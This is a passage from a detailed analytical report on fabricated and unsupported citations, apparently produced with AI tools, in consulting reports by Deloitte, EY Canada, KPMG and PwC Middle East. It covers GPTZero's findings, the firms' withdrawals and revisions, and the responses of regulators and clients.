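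Deloitte told The Canadian Press in March 2026 that it had revised the plan, again with "a small number" of citation corrections. It did not say how many. Press coverage up to late August 2026 does not mention any published results from the full review.

By then Deloitte was standing by its recommendations, while the department was defending the plan on different grounds. The department told Brake that the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting staff needs, which it said was unaffected by errors in the "report summary". That is plausible for the model, since a forecast of how many nurses the province will need does not obviously depend on an article about recruitment costs. It is a weaker defence of the recommendations, several of which concern recruitment and retention. "Summary" is an odd word for a document with a false reference on page 207, unless the department meant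 the entire written report as opposed to the model.

### New rules for contractors

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's AI policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), dates from 17 April 2025, six weeks before Deloitte's plan came out, and its stated audience includes consultants and vendors. The Canadian Press obtained a copy of Deloitte's contract, signed in 2023, and found no terms on whether or how the firm could use AI.

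After the Education Accord affair, The Independent asked whether the government would review its AI policies, and the premier's office replied that it was "not prioritizing" a review. But two days after the Deloitte story appeared, Wakeham's office said he had asked the minister for government services, Mike Goosney, to look at what guidelines could prevent a repeat. On 2 December the procurement agency added AI terms to its contract templates, and new bidding forms followed on 15 January 2026.

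The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the new terms, under which bidders "must declare" every intended use of AI on a separate form. The government can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and can order suppliers to disable AI functions in whatever they deliver. Barry Petten, the procurement minister, said the province could also refuse a proposed use of AI or audit it.

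Some of this suits software better than consulting, because a finished report has no AI functions to disable. The declaration might not have helped in this case either. The province asked for bids in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, so a bidder could hardly have declared a plan to use it. An audit during the work would have been more likely to find the problem, if it had included checking the references.

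Still, the province went further than most. The Canadian Press asked every province about its procurement documents. Alberta expects companies to document their use of AI in case of an audit, and Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia require openness about AI in information technology contracts. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no provisions on AI.

In March 2026, The Independent was still waiting for Goosney's department to provide an update on his review. By then, the government's chief information office was leading a separate review of officials' own use of AI.

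### No refund on record

In November 2025, The Independent asked the government and Deloitte about a refund, and neither answered the question. In March 2026, the health department told The Canadian Press that it was "reviewing options related to compensation". No refund is on record as of late August 2026.

Yvette Coffey, president of the nurses' union, said Deloitte's fee could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year. Bruce argued that the province should pay far less than the full price, and that the hours officials had spent on the errors could count as damages.

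After currency conversion, the province paid Deloitte roughly four times as much as the Australian government had. Deloitte Canada publicly admitted using AI within days, sooner than Deloitte Australia had told that government, but it explained much less. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its Australian fee, but there is no record of it repaying Newfoundland and Labrador.

Deloitte also kept its other public work in Canada. The federal procurement department signed seven contracts with the firm in 2025, together worth about C$72 million, according to paNOW.

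### The complaint to the accounting regulator

Bruce also complained on 28 November 2025 to Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador (CPA NL), which licenses accountants in the province. He wanted it to say publicly that fabricated sources were unacceptable. In March 2026 CPA NL agreed to investigate, as Brake reported in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. CPA NL could suspend or restrict a firm's licence, send a case to a disciplinary panel or issue a caution.

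The investigation ended on 28 May without a ruling on the references. Trevor McCormick, the chair of the complaints committee, wrote to Bruce that the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with CPA NL. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered, but it was not a party to the contract and had no involvement in the plan. No member or student of CPA NL had worked on the plan either. The work was management consulting, which does not require an accounting licence, so the committee had no jurisdiction.

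Legal separation in these networks usually matters when a client in one country has a complaint about a firm in another, but here the two separate Deloitte companies were in the same country. Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, told Brake that big firms moved into consulting partly because it is lucrative and less regulated, and that Deloitte's consultants benefit from its auditors' reputation. Bruce called this "reputational laundering".

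The government named Deloitte Inc. as the plan's author in its May 2025 press release. But according to Bruce, the plan itself carried only the shared Deloitte brand, apart from a mark on the last page.

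## The EY and KPMG reports that were withdrawn

No client paid for the faulty reports that EY Canada and KPMG International published in late 2025, so there was no client to check them. GPTZero found the errors by running its reference checker on public reports by large consulting firms, which it collected with an automated search. It published its findings one report at a time, with verdicts on individual references and the reasons for them. Most of the verdicts hold up well, but GPTZero's totals include a few weaker ones.

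### EY Canada's guide to loyalty fraud

EY's *Points of Attack* (2025) is a 44-page guide to loyalty-point fraud, in which thieves break into customers' online accounts with airlines, hotels and supermarkets to spend or sell their points. EY describes methods of attack, such as trying passwords stolen from other websites, and recommends defences ranging from stronger logins to recording points on a blockchain. According to International Accounting Bulletin, EY's consultants in Canada used the guide to promote their cybersecurity services.

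The guide is dated 14 July 2025, but the EY web article that introduced it is dated 8 December. If EY had finished the text by July, it had almost five months to check the references before publishing the guide.

### The list of 27 references

EY used no footnotes, but it named some sources in the text and listed 27 at the end, each with a title, a short description and a web address. On 14 May 2026, GPTZero reported that 16 of the 27 were hallucinations, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*. GPTZero also told journalists that the guide was "72% AI-generated", a figure from its own text detector, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* put the number of bad references in the "dozens",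 but the whole list has only 27 entries.

One of the clearest cases is EY's citation of "Forbes – The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy". The web address EY gave includes the date 18 October 2023 and the name of Blake Morgan, who has written for Forbes, but it doesn't work. GPTZero found no article by Morgan with that title, although a 2020 Forbes article uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". Someone who copied the 2020 article's address from a browser would not have ended up with this one. EY also listed a numbered document from Gartner, a research company. The address for that document leads only to Gartner's main site, and GPTZero found no Gartner publication with a matching title.

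Some of GPTZero's other verdicts are less certain. EY's entry for "TechCrunch: Loyalty Program Breaches" links to a page that collects the site's articles on loyalty programmes. The page is real, and EY described the entry as "news coverage", so it may just be a lazy way of citing several articles. GPTZero's stated reason for flagging an article on the security site BleepingComputer is that the link is dead, though it acknowledged that the site might have removed the page. In its later work on KPMG, GPTZero excluded dead links from its definition of a vibe citation because people cause them too.

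A stricter count might therefore be slightly below 16. The list would still be unreliable, because GPTZero found that almost all of the web addresses were broken or fake, and ordinary link decay doesn't break most of a list's links in under a year.

### US$200 billion of what?

In the executive summary, EY put the global value of loyalty points at more than US$200 billion and wrote that 30–50% of them go unused. On those figures, the unused points are worth between US$60 billion and US$100 billion.

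On page 10, the same US$200 billion is the value of the unredeemed points alone. The total would then be US$400 billion if half of all points are unredeemed (200 ÷ 0.5), or about US$667 billion if only 30% are (200 ÷ 0.3). GPTZero gave the US$400 billion figure and called EY's two claims incompatible.

A more generous reading is that customers hold US$200 billion in points and will never spend 30–50% of them. Points disappear when customers spend them, so every point still in an account is unredeemed, and both pages would be right. *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, the web article by Regen, Handa and Galletto in which EY introduced the guide, fits this reading best. It describes "more than $200 billion in unredeemed value", of which 30–50% goes unused. But most people would take "unredeemed" and "unused" to mean the same thing and find the article's wording baffling.

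EY never defined the figure, so readers would have to check its sources to settle the question. The guide attributes it to the Forbes article as the value of the "loyalty economy" and to a McKinsey report as the value of unredeemed rewards. GPTZero judged that neither source exists. Consulting.ca printed another version of the figure, US$200 million.

### The McKinsey report and the trade blog

The McKinsey entry is "Loyalty Economics Report", dated 2022. EY said it estimated "$200 billion in unredeemed rewards globally" but gave only the address of McKinsey's home page. GPTZero concluded that the report does not exist and traced the entry to a blog post on Financial IT, a British fintech trade site.

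*Points to Value* (Salazar Genovez, 2025) cites the same title, publisher and year, with the description "estimates $200B in unredeemed rewards globally". The post appeared on 26 May 2025, seven weeks before the date on EY's guide. GPTZero called the two entries identical word for word, though they differ slightly in punctuation and number format. Two writers are unlikely to have invented the same title, year and description separately. EY's authors, or an AI tool they used, probably took the entry from the blog or from another page with the same wording.

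The McKinsey entry differs from the Forbes one because the made-up reference was already online when EY's guide appeared, whoever or whatever invented it. A person or a model with web search could have copied it accurately. The reference is still fabricated, and following the link would have been enough to raise doubts.

Ruben Salazar Genovez, who wrote the post, runs Gennius XYZ, a company that turns loyalty points into tradable digital tokens, and the post promotes a business partnership. The idea that a great deal of value sits idle in ordinary loyalty schemes suited his argument. He wrote that more than US$200 billion in points "sit idle each year", which sounds like a yearly amount rather than the total outstanding. Readers of the blog could see what he was selling and discount the number, but EY's guide cited McKinsey as the source.

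### Other figures in the EY guide

GPTZero found two more statistics that EY described differently on different pages. On page 6, EY credited Paystone, a Canadian payments company, with the finding that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud. On page 11, it credited Forter, a fraud prevention company. The number appears on both companies' websites, but GPTZero traced it to what seems to be a 2017 survey by the polling company Ipsos. EY also wrote that loyalty fraud had risen 89% "since 2019", and five pages later that it had risen 89% between 2018 and 2019. Forter's published index partly confirms the second version, which means the first presented an old one-year rise as a recent trend.

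More problems of this kind are easy to find in EY's text:

- EY put fraudulent redemptions in the United States at US$3.1 billion on page 6 and at about US$1 billion a year on page 11. The estimates come from different organisations and may measure different things, but EY did not comment on the gap.
- It cited "Statista (2023)" for the claim that loyalty fraud makes up 31% of fraud attempts against online merchants. The only Statista entry in the reference list is a table of prices for illegal digital goods on the dark web.
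- It classified a 2024 case at a British retail chain as insider fraud, then explained that attackers had used modified phones and software that imitates a phone to get past the app's checks. Nothing in that description involves an insider.

EY also presented four detailed case studies without naming the organisations. In one, an employee of a grocery chain in the Asia-Pacific region adjusted customers' balances in return for cash in 2023, which cost the chain more than US$500,000. The guide's list of notable breaches includes a Canadian pharmacy chain that lost $500,000 to insider fraud in the same year. These may be two real incidents. Consultants often have good reason to keep such victims anonymous, but readers cannot check the stories and, given the guide's reference list, have little reason to take them on trust.

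### EY withdraws the guide

After receiving GPTZero's news release, Going Concern planned to download the guide and check it, but EY had taken it down by the time Going Concern tried. According to Going Concern, EY told the *Financial Times* that the study "was not connected to work for any EY client". EY also said it takes accuracy seriously and has an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI".

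The point about clients is true in a narrow sense, but EY had used the guide to look for new clients. In the quoted statement, the firm did not say whether AI had written any of the text. It announced a review of how the guide came to be published, and withdrew the text without correcting it. By then, Australian newspapers had repeated some of the guide's claims.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's *Total Experience* (2025) was a much bigger project, covering 80,594 interviews about 2,684 brands in 16 countries. It was part of an annual survey in which KPMG International asks customers in several countries to rate the companies they deal with, then ranks the companies by score. That year's theme was "agentic AI", by which KPMG meant systems that can sense, reason and act independently. Such a system might rebook a passenger whose train is delayed, as well as answering questions about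 the delay as an ordinary chatbot would.

The 46-page report drew respectful coverage at first. CXM's *KPMG’s Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* called it a "deep dive" into several industries.

The problems are mainly in the section "Key insights by country and region", where KPMG described how companies in each country were using AI to serve customers. GPTZero noted that all 45 of the report's references belong to these short case studies. The survey scores come from KPMG's own interviews, not from these references.

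### Forty wrong titles

GPTZero wrote that 40 of the 45 titles were fake, and City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* repeated the number. It is easy to mistake this for 40 invented sources, but GPTZero's verdicts were much milder:

- 5 references exist.
- 28 have altered details but seem to point to real sources. GPTZero labelled 16 of these "hallucination" and 12 "unsure".
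- 12 are too vague to match with confidence.

KPMG had paraphrased the title in most of the 28 references. For example, it cited a Walmart page called "Introducing Scintilla" as "AI Analytics with Scintilla". GPTZero suggested a possible match even for each of the 12 vague references, such as a Czech bank's page about internet banking. GPTZero did not show that any of the 45 references was a complete fabrication like the Crawford books in Deloitte's Australian report. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* correctly described most of the references as loose paraphrases, but its statement that some had no matching original goes further than GPTZero's findings.

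KPMG's citations are difficult to match to sources because, like many consulting firms, it gave only a title, a publisher or website, and a year, sometimes with an author. EY's readers could click on a link and see that it failed, but KPMG's readers had to search for a title that was probably wrong.

The difference between "hallucination" and "unsure" is also fairly small. GPTZero mostly used "unsure" when only the title was wrong and "hallucination" when the author or date was wrong as well, but it didn't do so consistently. It labelled a reference to a health service press release "unsure" although both the title and author were wrong, and labelled one to a Japanese railway's press release a "hallucination" although only the title was wrong. The combined figure of 28 is therefore more useful than either 16 or 12.

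"Exists" is a generous label too. GPTZero noted a wrong author or year in three of the five references that received it.

### Whether the sources support the case studies

GPTZero then checked the 33 references it could match against the case studies that cited them. It found that 12 sources supported KPMG's text, 7 supported it in part and 14 did not. Combining GPTZero's two sets of verdicts gives the following counts:

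| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the text | Supports part of it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 33 |

Eleven of the 28 altered or doubtful references lead to a source that supports KPMG's text. One of them gives the wrong title and date for an announcement about Zelora, an Australian home energy product, but the announcement supports KPMG's case study. Of the five correct references, only one fully supports the text. Five is too few to compare rates reliably, but the counts give no sign that KPMG's text was more trustworthy where the reference was correct.

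Only references 32 to 40, for Slovakia, Switzerland and Türkiye, have quotation marks around their titles. These nine include four of the five references that exist and none of the 16 hallucinations. GPTZero suggested that a person had edited them or that a better tool had produced them. The case studies did not show a similar improvement. GPTZero could assess five of the nine, and only one was fully supported.

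GPTZero wrote that about half of the claims "appear to be fake or misattributed", and City AM repeated this. The table does not quite support it. Of the 33 claims GPTZero could assess, 14 (42%) were unsupported. Adding the 7 partly supported claims makes 21, which is 64% of the 33 or 47% of all 45. Only the 47% figure is close to half, and it requires counting partial support as failure and assuming that nothing is wrong with the 12 claims GPTZero could not assess. An unsupported claim can also be true, so "fake" is too strong without more evidence.

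The reasons GPTZero gave are more revealing than the totals. In 11 of the 14 failures, the missing element was the AI agents. GPTZero's examples include:

- KPN, a Dutch telecoms company. The source does mention "agents", but they are human beings.
- JR East, a Japanese railway. According to KPMG, it used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The source is a press release from 2019, years before companies could buy such agents, and there is nothing about AI in it.
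- Toyota, UNIQLO and a Philippine bank. The sources are about the right companies but do not mention agents.

Many of these companies probably do use some form of AI, but KPMG's report repeatedly exaggerated it into the kind the report was about, which KPMG also hoped to help its clients adopt.

Sometimes the text also misstated who was doing what. KPMG said that Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, was using AI agents for real-time analysis. GPTZero matched the reference to a press release about Verbund's investment arm funding Qurrent, a Swedish start-up. Qurrent is developing software for businesses to manage energy across a grid, but the case study was about household appliances and electric cars.

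A few of the ratings are questionable. GPTZero gave a source on Mercedes-Benz only "partial support" on the grounds that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor one, but that is irrelevant to whether the source supports the text. One of the 14 failures may be a layout mistake, since GPTZero thought the footnote was placed two paragraphs too late. GPTZero gave no reason for three ratings of partial or no support. Correcting all of these would move a few entries between columns but would not change the pattern about agents.

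### What the four organisations said

The *Financial Times* took some of the case studies to the organisations they described. International Accounting Bulletin reported KPMG's claims and the replies:

| Organisation | What KPMG wrote about its AI agents | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, a Swiss bank | They work across investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform developed with Microsoft | "Factually incorrect" |
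| Swiss Federal Railways | They help passengers plan, book and improve journeys, taking account of carbon impact | "Not accurate" |
| Transport for London | They predict congestion, tailor updates for commuters and coordinate different kinds of transport | "Misleading" |
| NHS Greater Manchester, part of the English health service | They predict readmissions, prioritise patients and automate referrals | "Doesn't really align" with the apparent source |

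GPTZero had already rated all four sources as failing to support KPMG's text, so the replies are good evidence for its method. They are also more direct evidence than its ratings, because UBS and the railway know what software they run, while GPTZero could only compare a paragraph with a web page. The replies do not prove that GPTZero was right about the other ten failures.

The replies varied in strength. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways rejected KPMG's descriptions outright. Transport for London called its description "misleading", which leaves room for some truth, and it may well use AI to predict congestion. The NHS spokesperson said only that KPMG's description did not match a press release, which was about using AI to diagnose lung cancer, not automated referrals. That does not settle whether the NHS uses AI agents for anything. The Next Web therefore overstated the replies in the headline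 of *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, which reported that the organisations had called KPMG's claims inventions. The article itself uses the wording "either untrue or misleading".

UBS gave the firmest denial, and GPTZero counted only KPMG's reference for UBS, out of the four, as existing. For the London case study, KPMG cited Transport for London as the author of a post, but City AM reported that a blogger in Surrey had written it.

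### Errors outside the footnotes

Some of KPMG's mistakes were in claims that cited no source. On page 42, KPMG described Sara as the airline Emirates' mobile chatbot and said it could change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a physical robot assistant that Emirates introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings.

Another apparent error may not be one. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority", citing "KPMG research". A KPMG survey of chief executives published the same month gave a figure of 71%. City AM presented this as KPMG contradicting its own data, while GPTZero allowed that there could be an innocent explanation. The questions may have differed, because the 71% called AI "a top investment priority". An executive can have several top priorities but only one that ranks first, so the 71% figure should be higher. This is hard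 to confirm because KPMG did not identify the research behind the 55%.

The survey chapters also contain mistakes. In the Belgian edition, KPMG wrote that customers reported an improvement of 1–2% "across all markets and sectors", but the table on the same page shows a fall of 2.4% in Türkiye and a rise of only 0.1% in the United States. KPMG also gave healthcare the highest score of any sector, 7.90, and called it "well above" average. Two pages later, KPMG put healthcare only 0.3% above average. Its figures for banking and logistics imply an average of about 7.5, which would put healthcare about 5% above average.

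People make mistakes like these without AI, so the mistakes are poor evidence of how KPMG produced the report. But they suggest that nobody carefully checked the text against the tables before publication, even in the part based on KPMG's own data.

### KPMG withdraws the report

KPMG had pulled the report by 13 June 2026, the day after GPTZero's findings appeared. A spokesperson told City AM that KPMG International "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously" and was reviewing how the report came to be published. The spokesperson added that KPMG expected all its people to follow its AI guidelines, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

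KPMG did not directly admit in this statement that staff had used AI, but its reference to its AI guidelines suggests that they had. KPMG did not respond to the four organisations or say which case studies it still considered accurate. The Next Web described the review as KPMG's own investigation. Press coverage from June 2026 does not mention a result.

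## The four PwC Middle East reports

In July 2026, a month after KPMG withdrew its report, GPTZero published findings on four reports by PwC Middle East, a member firm with about 12,000 employees in twelve countries. The *Financial Times* verified the research, according to International Accounting Bulletin. GPTZero counted only four vibe citations in total, although The Next Web called the reports "stuffed with fake footnotes and made-up sources". Most of the faults GPTZero described involved real sources that did not support PwC's claims.

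### The reports and their readers

*Transforming governance* (2025), a PwC report for policymakers, promotes Citizen Pulse, a method for collecting public feedback and using it to improve government services.

PwC's *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* (2026) covers electric and self-driving vehicles in the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Arab states. PwC produced it with Earthna, a policy research centre that the Qatar Foundation set up. Most of the recommendations are for governments and regulators.

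PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* is about protecting electric cars and their chargers from hackers. It has recommendations for seven groups, including governments, power companies, insurers and car owners.

PwC's *Agentic AI*, from October 2024, is an "executive playbook" for business leaders in the Gulf. PwC also published it in Switzerland and released a Japanese translation, *エージェント型AI*.

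### Four false references

The first three reports list 72 references between them, and *Agentic AI* has at least ten more.

| Report | References | Vibe citations |
|---|---|---|
| *Transforming governance* | 17 | 2 |
| *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* | 37 | 1 |
| *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* | 18 | 1 |
| *Agentic AI* | At least 10 | 0 |

Fewer than one reference in twenty was therefore a vibe citation. In EY's guide, GPTZero had called 16 of 27 references hallucinations.

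Only one of the four references is clearly a complete fabrication, a study of air quality in Riyadh. Another is an altered reference to an article on self-driving cars. In the mobility report, PwC gave the right journal, volume and article number but the wrong year and the wrong authors, "Christoph, M & Schober, H".

The remaining two are in *Transforming governance*, and they are weaker cases. PwC listed "Artificial intelligence in government services" by MIT Technology Review and a 2018 World Economic Forum report on smart cities. GPTZero found neither title. The web addresses lead to general pages, one of articles about AI and one of reports, so these may be careless labels for a group of publications, like the TechCrunch entry in EY's list. GPTZero suggested a possible match for the first, but that article is from April 2026, after PwC's report came out.

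Seven of the 17 entries in that report's reference list have no number or footnote. Both false references are among those seven, and no claim in the text relies on them.

GPTZero's definition also leaves out some doubtful cases. In the cybersecurity report, PwC gave the right title for an article on electric vehicle security but named the wrong journal. GPTZero considered this a likely hallucination but rated it only "unsure", because the journal exists. Counting this citation would bring the total to five.

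MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* attributed fabricated citations to the four reports as a group, but GPTZero counted none in *Agentic AI*.

### Real sources that do not support the claims

GPTZero discussed three claims from each of the mobility, cybersecurity and AI reports, and four from *Transforming governance*. It judged that none of the 13 was supported by its cited source. GPTZero picked these examples because they were faulty, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In the KPMG case, by contrast, it assessed every reference it could match to a source.

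One clear mismatch is in *Agentic AI*, where PwC wrote that 73% of chief executives in the Middle East expected generative AI to significantly change how their companies create value within three years. The text names PwC's own survey of chief executives as the source, but the footnote leads to a VentureBeat article that does not mention the survey. Readers could still find the survey by name, and the claim may well be true despite the bad footnote. The Next Web gave the figure as 70%. The Japanese translation of the report has 73% and the same footnote.

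In the cybersecurity report, PwC wrote that about 60% of electric vehicle owners in the United States worried about the security of their cars and chargers. GPTZero did not find the figure in either of the two sources PwC cited. The text also names no survey that a reader could check instead.

PwC also cited an article about the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to support a claim involving Nvidia's Clara platform, but the article does not mention Clara. The clinic announced a collaboration with Nvidia in January 2025, three months after PwC published the playbook.

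A few of GPTZero's verdicts are open to argument:

- In the cybersecurity report, PwC advised carmakers on battery security under "Extended Producer Responsibility", a policy that makes producers responsible for products at the end of their life. GPTZero objected that the cited page covers packaging, not batteries. But PwC placed the footnote after its definition of the policy, which a page about packaging laws could support.
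- In the mobility report, PwC cited a German bus association for a graphic on "global megatrends". GPTZero called the source, which is entirely in German, seemingly unrelated to the graphic. One line of the graphic is about a shortage of public transport drivers in Germany, which probably explains how the source got there, although GPTZero found that it supported none of the claims.
- GPTZero wrote that the cybersecurity report is missing reference 5. PwC had used that number for a note about hydrogen vehicles on an earlier page.

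GPTZero acknowledged that PwC may have meant some sources to support only part of a passage. That could excuse several weak footnotes, but not the problem with Citizen Pulse.

### Citizen Pulse and its four governments

PwC described Citizen Pulse as a "data-driven framework" that draws on digital services, social media and records of service use, so that governments need not rely on surveys alone. It runs on "Customer Experience Insights", or CXi, which PwC also described rather vaguely. On page 8 of *Transforming governance*, PwC described how six countries collect public feedback and wrote that four of them used Citizen Pulse.

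| Country | PwC's claim | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Public institutions use Citizen Pulse data to refine their processes | Homepage of Borger.dk, the public services portal |
| Saudi Arabia | Public institutions use Citizen Pulse to drive reforms | Homepage of Vision 2030, the national development plan |
| United States | Agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration use Citizen Pulse and CXi | 2022 press release from Qualtrics, a survey software company |
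| Australia | Government services use Citizen Pulse to stay responsive and easy to use | Homepage of myGov, the federal services portal |

GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse on any of the four pages. The Qualtrics press release does not mention the two American agencies. Further searches turned up no public evidence that any of the four governments used the framework.

Consulting contracts can be confidential, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that PwC has no such clients. GPTZero does not report asking the governments, so on this point its case is weaker than the one against KPMG, where UBS and Swiss Federal Railways rejected the descriptions of their own systems. But PwC knows who its clients are, so if one of these governments did use Citizen Pulse, the firm could have cited a better source than a homepage.

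PwC's loose use of the name is part of the problem. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote of "capturing the citizen pulse", in lower case, to mean finding out what the public thinks. If Citizen Pulse means only that, Denmark does it, and GPTZero conceded that most governments do in some form. The claim would then be true, but it would not be a reason to hire PwC. Because the report promotes Citizen Pulse, policymakers who read that Danish institutions "use Citizen Pulse data" would reasonably conclude that Denmark is a customer.

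GPTZero found some evidence that PwC Australia ran surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, including one in New South Wales. It saw no sign of a connection between these and the Citizen Pulse in the 2025 report, but any connection is hard to check because PwC has since taken down the survey's web page and final report. The surveys could explain the name, and perhaps why Australia is on the list. They would still be poor evidence for PwC's claim, because the 2025 report presents Citizen Pulse as an advance on surveys, and a survey in Australia has no bearing on Denmark, Saudi Arabia or the United States.

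GPTZero's headline accused PwC of hallucinating both a product and its government customers. The accusation about the customers is stronger, because the framework could be real even if it had no users yet. PwC was offering it through named consultants, and *Citizen Pulse*, the web page for the report, gives contacts for it.

PwC went further on page 13, writing that regions with "AI-enabled Citizen Pulse systems" had seen more reliable services and fewer complaints about utilities. It named no region and cited no source, so it gave governments no way to check the claim, as they would want to do before paying for a similar system.

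### Thirteen million chargers

In the mobility report, PwC wrote that China sold nearly 13 million electric vehicles in 2024. In the next sentence, PwC wrote that China had the world's largest charging network, "with almost 13m". PwC cited the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2025* for the network. According to GPTZero, the IEA's figure for public charging points in China in 2024 is 3.58 million, so PwC's number was more than three and a half times the IEA's figure for public chargers.

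GPTZero suggested that an AI tool had misread a chart on the IEA's website and confused chargers with cars. GPTZero also wrote that the IEA's 2026 data show 13 million electric cars sold in China since 2010, which seems inconsistent with the Reuters article that PwC cited for nearly 13 million in a single year. A simpler possibility is that a person or a model mistakenly repeated the 13 million from the previous sentence of PwC's report.

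A third possibility is that PwC cited the wrong source for a correct number. The IEA's figure of 3.58 million covers only public chargers, and PwC did not write "public". A count that included private chargers, such as those in people's garages, would be much higher. But PwC did not say what it was counting, and its own cybersecurity report had forecast only 9.81 million charging points for China. The source in the footnote gives a different number, and PwC did not explain the difference.

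### The air quality study

The false reference in the cybersecurity report is to a 2024 article, "The impact of electric vehicle adoption on urban air quality in Riyadh". PwC listed three authors, a volume and issue of the *Journal of Transport & Health*, a page range and a digital object identifier (DOI). GPTZero found no trace of the article and no match in that volume of the journal. International Accounting Bulletin reported that there is no record of the study under the listed authors' names either.

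PwC cited the study as one of three references for a sentence saying that carmakers were improving battery cooling systems for desert heat and that protecting those systems from hackers was becoming critical. Even a real study of Riyadh's air would have offered little support for either claim.

In the sentence before it, PwC said that drivers in the Middle East were particularly focused on the security of connected systems in their cars. That sentence has no footnote, so PwC may have meant the three references to cover it as well. The Riyadh study is the only one of the three with a title about the region. The others are the security article with the wrong journal and an Indian newspaper article about American worries over Chinese cars. Without the invented study, PwC's claim about these drivers had no visible regional source.

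### What PwC changed

PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it was updating a limited number of citations and that its responsible AI practices included quality control processes for research, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Decoder noted that PwC did not explain how the errors got into the reports. Prickett wrote in Compliance Week that the firm was reassessing all four reports.

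PwC revised one of the reports, *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape*, and the new version ends with the line "Last reviewed: August 2026". It correctly credits the self-driving car article to Johannes Betz's team instead of Christoph and Schober, and replaces the German bus association with four other sources. It also cites a different World Economic Forum report for a chart that GPTZero had been unable to find in the one originally cited. At least five other sources from the original are gone.

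PwC changed figures as well as citations. It cut the size of China's charging network from "almost 13m" to "almost 3m", which is too low for a network of 3.58 million, and still cites the same IEA report. It also changed the date by which more than 90% of the GCC's population is expected to live in urban areas from 2035 to 2050, again without changing the source. PwC does not tell readers in the new version that it corrected anything, so anyone who had already used the 13 million figure would have to compare the two versions to discover the change.

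There is no public record of PwC correcting or withdrawing the other three reports. Its web page for the cybersecurity report was still online in late November 2026, without a correction note. In the footer, PwC discloses that its website contains AI-assisted content, but the notice covers the whole site, and PwC may have added it before GPTZero published anything.

EY Canada withdrew its guide in May 2026 and KPMG withdrew its report in June, so PwC was the only one of the three to revise a report and keep it available. Revision suits the mobility report because most of its text does not depend on the faulty sources. It would not work for *Transforming governance*, which claims that four governments use Citizen Pulse, because a better citation cannot fix that claim unless it is true.

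## How the firms, their critics and their clients explain the errors

PwC Middle East changed some of its citations without explaining how the errors arose. EY Canada and KPMG International announced reviews, but no results are on record. Only Deloitte Australia has described in any detail what its staff did with AI. Senators, academics, journalists and GPTZero have offered their own explanations, and some have offered more than one.

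### A lapse in review

Taken together, the firms' statements argue that language models make mistakes, so the firms require a person to check whatever a model produces. In these reports, by their account, somebody skipped the check or did it badly. The firms say the mistakes are in the references and not in the analysis, so the findings stand once the references are corrected. They also say staff can prevent a repeat by following the existing rules.

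No single firm has argued in full that the errors happened because people did not properly review AI output. KPMG said that it expected "human oversight" of AI output, and Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following the proper review process.

Deloitte is the main firm claiming that its findings stand. In the revised Australian report, the firm wrote that its changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations", as Paoli reported. Deloitte Canada gave Fortune (2025) a similar assurance about its health plan. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports and have not publicly defended the contents. PwC said it was updating "supporting" citations, which implies that the claims were sound.

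*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte's internal review blamed human error but reached no conclusion about whether staff had misused AI tools.

Some outsiders also blame people more than software. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, written for human resources managers, pointed out that people had decided not to tell the client about the chatbot. It also reported that Deloitte wrote to Finance again on 12 September 2025 to withdraw its claim that DEWR had known the cause, and presented the claim as a misunderstanding. Deloitte told officials that it had used no AI to review the faulty report. That fits the firm's explanation that a check was missed, since the remedy would be to do that check.

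Terry Flew, who co-directs a centre on AI and trust at the University of Sydney, compared AI to the spell checker in Word. He told Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, that banning AI from official documents was "impossible", but that governments could put conditions in their contracts.

Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, agrees that AI is acceptable with proper oversight, but he blames the firms' controls as well as the person who missed an error. He told Raconteur that the use of AI varies "by team, by partner, by the nature of the engagement" and called the EY case a "governance and accountability issue". In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator, warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and other automated tools affected the quality of their audits, according to Paoli.

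If Cremins is right, telling staff to follow the existing policy will not be enough, because the firms cannot reliably tell whether staff are following it.

### A defective product

Christopher Rudge, the academic who found the errors in Deloitte's Australian report, and two senators argue that the client should get all of its money back because it did not receive what it paid for. In their view, a government that buys expert advice is paying for conclusions based on evidence, and the references let it see what that evidence is. If a reference is invented, the consultants cannot have relied on the work it names, and adding a real one afterwards does not change how they reached their conclusion.

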